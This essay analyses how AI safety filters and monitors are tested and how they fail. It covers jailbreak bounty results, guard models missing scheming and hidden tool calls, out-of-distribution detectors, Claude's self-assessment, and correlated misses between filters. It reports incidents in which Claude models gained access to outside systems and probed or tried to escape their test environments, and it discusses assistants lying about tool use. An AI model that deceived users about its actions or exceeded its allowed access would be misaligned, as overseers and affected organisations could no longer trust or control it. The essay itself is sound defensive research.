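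The drop in compute is dramatic, but the evidence for better robustness is weaker because the red team found so few vulnerabilities. Four of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest system were universal jailbreaks, which got answers to all eight questions. At the same rates, the red team would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks in its 198,000 attempts on the final system. It found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreaks. If every attempt were independent, a test of this size on a system as weak as the oldest one would still find at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreaks about 32% of the time.

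The attempts weren't independent, so even these figures probably overstate the evidence. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between tests. The time needed to find a jailbreak gives some further evidence of improvement. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took 27 hours to find on average, by the finders' own estimates, while the only one against the exchange filter took 100 hours.

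The two-stage system in the third row shows how much a result depends on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in full detail. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result therefore didn't extend to attackers with more skill and better tools than the participants had.

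An attacker who gets past a filter may still receive a wrong answer, because the attack itself can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the type that had beaten the older filters to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two attacks is a reason for caution, since someone might find another that reduces accuracy less.

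### How far a clean result should change a belief

Some critics of safety benchmarks dismiss clean results as almost worthless. Kaur argues that their value depends on how rare the failure is, and calculates it by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the failure rate is p₁, which is too high. Under the other, it is p₀, which is acceptable. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the rate is too high shrink by the factor

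[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

If someone initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, finding no failures in 520 test prompts reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability only falls to 44%. When both rates are this low, the test is likely to find no failures either way, so that result does little to distinguish them.

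The table gives the number of clean trials needed when the acceptable rate is half the rate in question.

| Failure rate in question | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. The sets are large enough to detect failures that occur about once in 100 trials but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models' failure rates is harder. Reliably detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,700 prompts per model, and the eight sets would detect it only 15–59% of the time.

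The figures at the top of the table are less reassuring than they may seem. A clean result can be good evidence that a filter's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but a filter that misses one in 200 requests for help with a weapon is still dangerous. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and the failure rates are assumptions based on published estimates. Two of the eight test sets don't measure harmful output directly, and one of those two measures how often a model refuses safe requests.

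Kaur measured how closely test prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real questions. But most users aren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

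For campaigns by skilled attackers, the same formula applies with the campaign's chance of success in place of the failure rate. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a weak filter and 10% of the time against a strong one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the filter is weak ninefold. If the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against the strong filter, five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than eightfold. To interpret a red team's failures, the developer therefore needs to know how often it succeeds against filters that are good enough, as well as against weak ones.

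Kaur recommends measuring a red team's skill with a positive control, which here would be a filter that the developer already knows to be weak. If the red team can't beat that filter either, its failure to beat the new one is little evidence that the new one is strong. Anthropic's tests include something close to a positive control, because a similar programme found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest system. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final system is therefore stronger evidence of its robustness, though the oldest system was under attack for far longer.

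Published results often leave out the numbers that such calculations need. Across nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. It comes from the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, for a total of 1,640, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

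### New wordings and unnamed harms

Anthropic's red-teamers could win only by getting answers to questions that Anthropic had written in advance, all about weapons. They could succeed by finding a new way to ask those questions, but not by finding a new kind of harm. For example, someone who got Claude to lie about what a tool had done would have won nothing, and the result would not have appeared in any of the figures above.

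The chemical-weapons filter was trained to pass other kinds of harmful content. Its constitution lists phishing scams, fake IDs and computer viruses among the content to treat as harmless, because the filter is meant to detect only chemical weapons. This is a sensible way to build a specialised filter with few false alarms, and Anthropic can use other safeguards for other harms. But a filter built this way can be very hard to beat within its subject and still have no coverage outside it.

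In the MOOD benchmark, by contrast, guard models that hadn't trained on insecure code missed all of it, even though nobody had disguised it. Anthropic's filters mostly caught familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar disguises. Their success is therefore evidence that a filter can handle some new kinds of input, but not that it can catch new kinds of failure.

A red team can look for unnamed harms if its instructions are broad enough, such as to report anything that could hurt a user. The Good-Turing estimate would then be more useful, because the record could include kinds of failure that nobody had listed. The testers still have to recognise a failure, and the developer has to act on their doubts, which OpenAI failed to do before the GPT-4o update. Testers who share the developer's assumptions about users will tend to overlook the same people the developer overlooks, which is part of what Gaikwad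 calls the threat-model coverage gap.

A constitution lets a developer cover a new kind of harm fairly quickly, but a red team or someone else has to discover the harm first. The developer then adds a category, generates examples and retrains the filter, without waiting for people to collect data. Sharma and colleagues used this flexibility during development whenever they noticed a weakness, and they expect continued testing to find more.

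## Can a filter be made to catch failures it was not trained on?

Adding examples to a filter's training data works only after someone has found the new kind of harm. Developers have tried three methods that need no such examples: flagging unfamiliar text, using a general-purpose language model to judge each conversation, and running several filters together in the hope that one catches what another misses.

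### Two measures of unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar a text is, whether or not it is harmful. Feng and colleagues added several of these detectors to the guard models in MOOD.

One detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict safe conversations from the training set, including the user's messages. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability pᵢ, the standard formula is

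perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ).

If every token in a 500-token conversation has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If half the tokens are unexpected flattery, with a probability of 0.2 each, the perplexity rises to about 3.2. If only ten tokens are strange, with a probability of 0.01 each, it rises to just 2.2. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in real conversations. Perplexity worked well on sycophancy, where flattering language runs through the whole reply, and badly on deception about tools, where a few odd tokens barely change the average.

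The Mahalanobis distance uses the guard's activations instead. The team recorded them for safe training conversations and calculated how they vary. If the numbers vary independently of one another, the distance D of a new conversation x is given by

D² = Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ)²,

where μᵢ is the mean of the i-th number over the safe conversations and sᵢ its standard deviation. The full formula also allows for correlations. Suppose safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A new conversation 10 away from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, while one only 5 away in the second has a distance of 10.

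The Mahalanobis distance can therefore detect a change in a feature that has no weight in a guard's score because it hardly varied in training, like the false reports about tools in the two-feature classifier. Such a feature has a small sᵢ, so even a modest change in it produces a large distance, as long as the guard's activations still contain the feature.

### Adding unfamiliarity to the guard's score

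Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of score in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. A conversation with a guard score of −6 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 gets a combined score of 0 and passes. Another with the same guard score and a distance of 90 gets 3, so the monitor flags it even though the guard classified it as safe.

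λ sets how far unfamiliarity can override the guard. The team used the largest λ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and didn't use the unseen failures to choose it. They again set the threshold so that the monitor could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. When they used both detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

The table gives recall for the guard built on Gemma 2 9B.

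| Unseen failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
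| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

An improvement of about eight percentage points is useful, especially since it needs no examples of the failures. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination built on the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard about 20 times larger that had no detector. But nearly all of the improvement came from the four kinds of failure that the guard already caught fairly often. For the other three, the Mahalanobis distance raised recall several-fold but still left more than 90% of the failures undetected. Perplexity slightly worsened detection of both kinds of deception about tools.

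### The cost in harmless text

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar kinds of harmless text. To test an unfamiliar kind, Feng and colleagues ran the monitors on the 500 safe conversations they had translated into Swahili. They also tried another signal of unfamiliarity, which comes from having a model trained to follow instructions rate how certain it is about the conversation.

| Monitor | Average recall, seven unseen failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
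|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With the model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

False alarms on Swahili rose with each improvement in recall, except for a small drop in the last row. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were in a language like Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would have an overall false-positive rate of about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4%), twice its target. For a service that aims for 0.1%, the same share of traffic would raise the rate to about 11 times the target.

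The team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector. The detector then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, down from 98.4%, and average recall on the failures stayed the same. A developer could repeat this whenever reviewers find that a group of flagged conversations is harmless. But 7.6% is still far too high for a filter that blocks, and real traffic contains many kinds of unfamiliar but harmless conversations, which someone has to notice one kind at a time. The test also had no harmful conversations in Swahili. Once Swahili counts as familiar, the detector may add little protection there, and the guard has to detect the harm by itself.

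More worryingly, comparing the two tables shows that the guard with Mahalanobis distance, at the same λ and threshold, flagged 98.4% of harmless translations but only 8.5% of conversations in which the assistant secretly used a tool. The detector finds whatever differs most in the activations, and a difference that matters for safety, such as a change in the assistant's honesty, can be small.

### Learning only from safe text

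Ganguly and colleagues go further and use no harmful examples. Their system, Trust the Typical (T3), appeared in February 2026 and classifies a text as safe if it resembles ordinary, acceptable use. It relies on the assumption that an attack must depart from natural language to work.

T3 starts from about 40,000 safe prompts in three public collections of instructions. Three encoders, models that turn text into embeddings, process each prompt. For a new text, T3 then computes four features per encoder, using neighbourhoods like those in the coverage metric of Naeem and colleagues:

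- whether the text falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe example
- how many safe neighbourhoods contain it
- whether any safe example falls inside the text's own neighbourhood
- what share of the safe examples do

A second model learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal for safe text, and T3 flags texts whose combination is unusual. The last two features depend on how far a text is from its neighbours among the other texts being tested, so a prompt's score can depend on what else is in the batch.

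The team tested two versions of the second model. The results below are for the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSet-X, code | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
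| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3's best results are remarkable for a system that has never seen a harmful example. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in false positives on OffensEval compared with the best competitor, which they identify as DuoGuard, with a false positive rate of 75.2%. But their own table lists a rate of 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial classifier of toxic comments, so the reduction is about 26-fold. On another set of hateful tweets, Perspective API's rate is 10.7% and T3's is 3.5%, and on Civil Comments Perspective API does slightly better than T3.

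The choice of harmless prompts matters more than the choice of competitor. The harmful items in each test come from the benchmark, while the harmless ones come from the same general mix of instructions that T3 was trained on. A detector could therefore do very well on OffensEval by flagging every tweet, so a fair test would include harmless tweets.

The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. Its AUROC on toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 in 14 languages, although its safe examples were in English. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a geometric signature that doesn't depend on language. But if the harmless prompts in the comparison are in English, toxic Hindi prompts might stand out because they are in Hindi, as harmless Swahili did in MOOD. The encoders can process many languages, which may reduce the problem, but settling the question would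 require testing harmless prompts in the same languages as the toxic ones.

T3 did badly where harmful requests look most like ordinary ones. One version was only slightly better than guessing on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. The other version, based on a Gaussian mixture, reached 0.68 on XSTest and 0.73 on BeaverTails, still below several ordinary guards. Part of the paper's mathematics predicts this weakness. If a share α of harmful text lies outside the region that safe text occupies, then with enough safe examples the first feature identifies only that share. The other features can still help if harmful text is unusually common in some part of the region, but they detect a difference between two populations, and a single prompt in that part may be harmless.

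T3 compares well with a separate guard model on computing overhead. The team built it into a system for serving language models and checked the output every 20 tokens, which slowed generation by 1.5% on a small workload and 6% on a large one. About 1,000 safe examples were enough for an AUROC of around 0.9 on most benchmarks. But the accuracy tests mainly used prompts and posts by people, so they are weak evidence of how well T3 would detect a harmful answer from a model.

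### When harm looks ordinary

How much an unfamiliar text should worry an operator depends on how often harmless text is unfamiliar too. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after a flag = odds before × (share of harmful text flagged / share of harmless text flagged).

Suppose 100 responses in a million are harmful, and the detector flags half of them. On a general chatbot, where requests vary widely, it might also flag 2% of harmless responses. Only about one flag in 400 would then be correct. A bank's assistant that answers questions about accounts has much narrower traffic. If the detector flagged 0.05% of harmless responses there, about one flag in 11 would be correct. Flagging unfamiliar responses is therefore most useful for narrow services, or where a person reviews the flags before anyone is blocked.

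The detector doesn't help if the harm looks ordinary. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes such a case from 2026. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying a virus. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic said it couldn't tell what the researchers intended. It closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with attempts to hide their locations and activities. Much of that evidence came from how they used the service, so a filter that checked only the proposal would have missed it.

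An operator can catch new kinds of failure by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A filter this broad doesn't need to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones, so it can catch a new kind of dangerous question as easily as an old one, provided it recognises the question as biology. Anthropic expected many false positives and sent the blocked questions to a less capable model. It accepted the false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but few services could treat every subject that way.

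Another approach is to look at more than one exchange. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a system that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. It searches for patterns across many requests, because an attacker can split an operation into parts that each look harmless. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a case for the customer's security team. Searching across requests can reveal harm that no single response contains, but someone still has to decide which patterns count as suspicious.

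### Asking the model about its own conversation

A general-purpose model might recognise harm in ordinary-looking text because it understands what the text is for. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude this way. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

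The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas some separate safety models use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

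凤凰网 also describes the training. A stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. This stage trained Claude to produce only the assessments, so that it wouldn't also learn to produce the harmful material in the conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using a valid format and for getting the verdict, category, subcategory and refusal right. A further reward depended on how close its priority score was to the teacher's.

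Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out harm that both miss. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 70. Self-assessment then flags about 55 of those 70. Its true recall is 55% if it misses the other 30 and 85% if it catches them all, but the published figure would be 78% either way. The false-positive rate may be overstated. If the stronger classifier's labels also determine what counts as harmless, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches is counted as a false alarm. And if that classifier resembles the teacher, part of the agreement shows only that Claude learned to copy its teacher.

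凤凰网 reports a more direct test of unfamiliar harm, in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Recall on the missing kind barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80–90% or more. In MOOD, by contrast, guards without examples of insecure code caught none of it.

The two experiments differ, however, because Claude surely knew what fraud was before anyone trained it to assess conversations, both from its general training and from its other safety training. The result is closer to that of Islam and Surdeanu, whose prompt filter did almost as well on three of four topics missing from its data. It suggests that a capable model doesn't need examples of every harm it already understands, but it is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody has described. Self-assessment also looks for harmful requests, so it may not count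 a conversation as misuse if the user asks for something innocent and the assistant lies about having done it.

The quality of the judgement depends heavily on the model. In tests on four sizes of model, 凤凰网 reports recall of about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. In MOOD, Feng and colleagues also found low recall when they asked an instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B to rate conversations against written rules. It caught an average of 13.6% across the seven unseen failures, less than half the trained guard's rate. However, it caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any other method in their comparison.

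Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case it found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the existing filters had gaps and that self-assessment can find some of them. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many others every method missed.

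Self-assessment flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic still relies on other safeguards to stop harmful responses in real time, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. 凤凰网 reports that every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious ones in a day to the safety team. This allows the team to act on a pattern when no single flag would justify it, but only after the user has received the responses.

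Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time filter, but it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that when a filter blocks attempts, attackers can see which ones failed and keep rewording them until one succeeds. They get no such feedback from a silent flag.

O'Shei (2026) also objects, in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a model persuaded by a clever prompt to cooperate must then judge the same conversation with that prompt still in its context. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation but hasn't taken part in it. When self-assessment runs alongside Claude's own refusals, its misses may therefore be concentrated in the conversations where Claude has failed to refuse.

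### Filters that miss the same things

O'Shei's objection is about correlation, which determines how much protection a second filter adds. Suppose two filters miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful responses, and a response gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is m₁m₂. In general it is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two results is then the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)), gives ρ.

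If two filters each miss 20% of harmful responses, the share that both miss is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their errors. That is 4% when the errors are independent, 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the second filter adds nothing.

Two unrelated filters can still make strongly correlated errors, because some kinds of harm are hard for both to catch. In the following invented example, the two filters' misses are independent within each kind of harm.

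| Kind of harm | Share of harmful responses | Each filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Unfamiliar | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Each filter misses 20% overall, so a developer who assumed their misses were independent would expect the pair to miss 4%. The pair misses 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and almost all of those misses are unfamiliar harm. A developer who tested only on familiar harm would conclude that the pair misses one response in 400.

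MOOD shows that combining filters can fail to help when they are too similar. Feng and colleagues combined five guard models by using the highest of their five scores, in the hope that at least one would give an unfamiliar failure a high score. Average recall on the seven unseen failures was 29.5%, slightly below the 31.3% of a single guard. The five guards' outputs were all highly correlated. Using the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations a little, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and here recall did not improve in return.

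Adding the two OOD detectors to one guard worked better than adding four more guards, presumably because the detectors measure something the guards don't. Anthropic's pairing of an activation probe with a text classifier has the same advantage. Using filters that read or measure different things seems to matter more than using more filters.

The formula for joint misses leaves out false alarms. As with the union of six guards in MOOD, two filters that each flag 1% of harmless responses can together flag up to 2%. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, which also raises m₁ and m₂.

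The formula also assumes that both filters run on everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Filters that depend on the same routing can all fail to run at once, and their benchmark error rates wouldn't reveal it.

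The most independent layer may be one that doesn't judge text. O'Shei recommends pairing self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's arguments can't bypass. For example, if an assistant can send an email only after the user clicks to confirm it, it can't send one secretly, even if every filter misses the deception. Such a control needs no examples of the failure, but it covers only the actions that somebody thought to restrict, and it can't stop bad advice.

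A developer can measure ρ only on harm for which examples exist. For a kind of failure nobody has seen, the layers' miss rates and the correlation between them are both unknown, so having many layers does not guarantee a low joint miss rate.

### From a discovered failure to an updated filter

When one of these methods finds a new kind of text, the developer can use that text to improve the others. A reviewer checks what an OOD detector or a general model has flagged, then adds harmless text to the examples of familiar text, like the 20 Swahili conversations, and harmful text to the filter's training data, perhaps with synthetic variations. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has already helped to improve Anthropic's other classifiers in this way. The developer can also fix the chatbot itself. Anthropic describes working with its fine-tuning teams to update the reward models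 used in training, or changing the standing instructions of a model already in use.

The developer then has to test the filter again on the old harms as well as the new one, because training it to catch one harm can make it worse at catching another. In MOOD, training a guard on insecure code lowered its recall on scheming.

All of this takes time, during which the old filter stays in use. Suppose an update to a chatbot introduces a new kind of failure that occurs 20 times a day, and the filter catches 10% of the cases. If it takes 14 days for someone to notice, three to collect and label examples, and four to retrain and test the filter, 378 harmful responses get through before the new filter is ready. With 90% recall, the new filter lets through two a day. Retraining in one day instead of four would prevent 54 of the 378, while noticing a week earlier would prevent 126.

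Noticing a failure can take much longer than two weeks. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It identified those transcripts only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

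The filter for this kind of failure came after the four intrusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic said on August 31 that it had built and deployed a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced models as agents. Both measures may well prevent a repetition.

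Automated red-teaming can shorten the search for some failures. Anthropic compared an automated system with human testers on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers took weeks or months. As in Anthropic's earlier tests, though, the system didn't have to find a new kind of harm.

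For an unnamed kind of harm, the delay depends on how often someone recognises a case. If reviewers or users recognise and report one case in 200, an average of 200 cases will occur by the first report. A developer may be able to tolerate that many cases of mild flattery and repair the filter afterwards, but if a failure can kill someone, the first example to train on may be a death.
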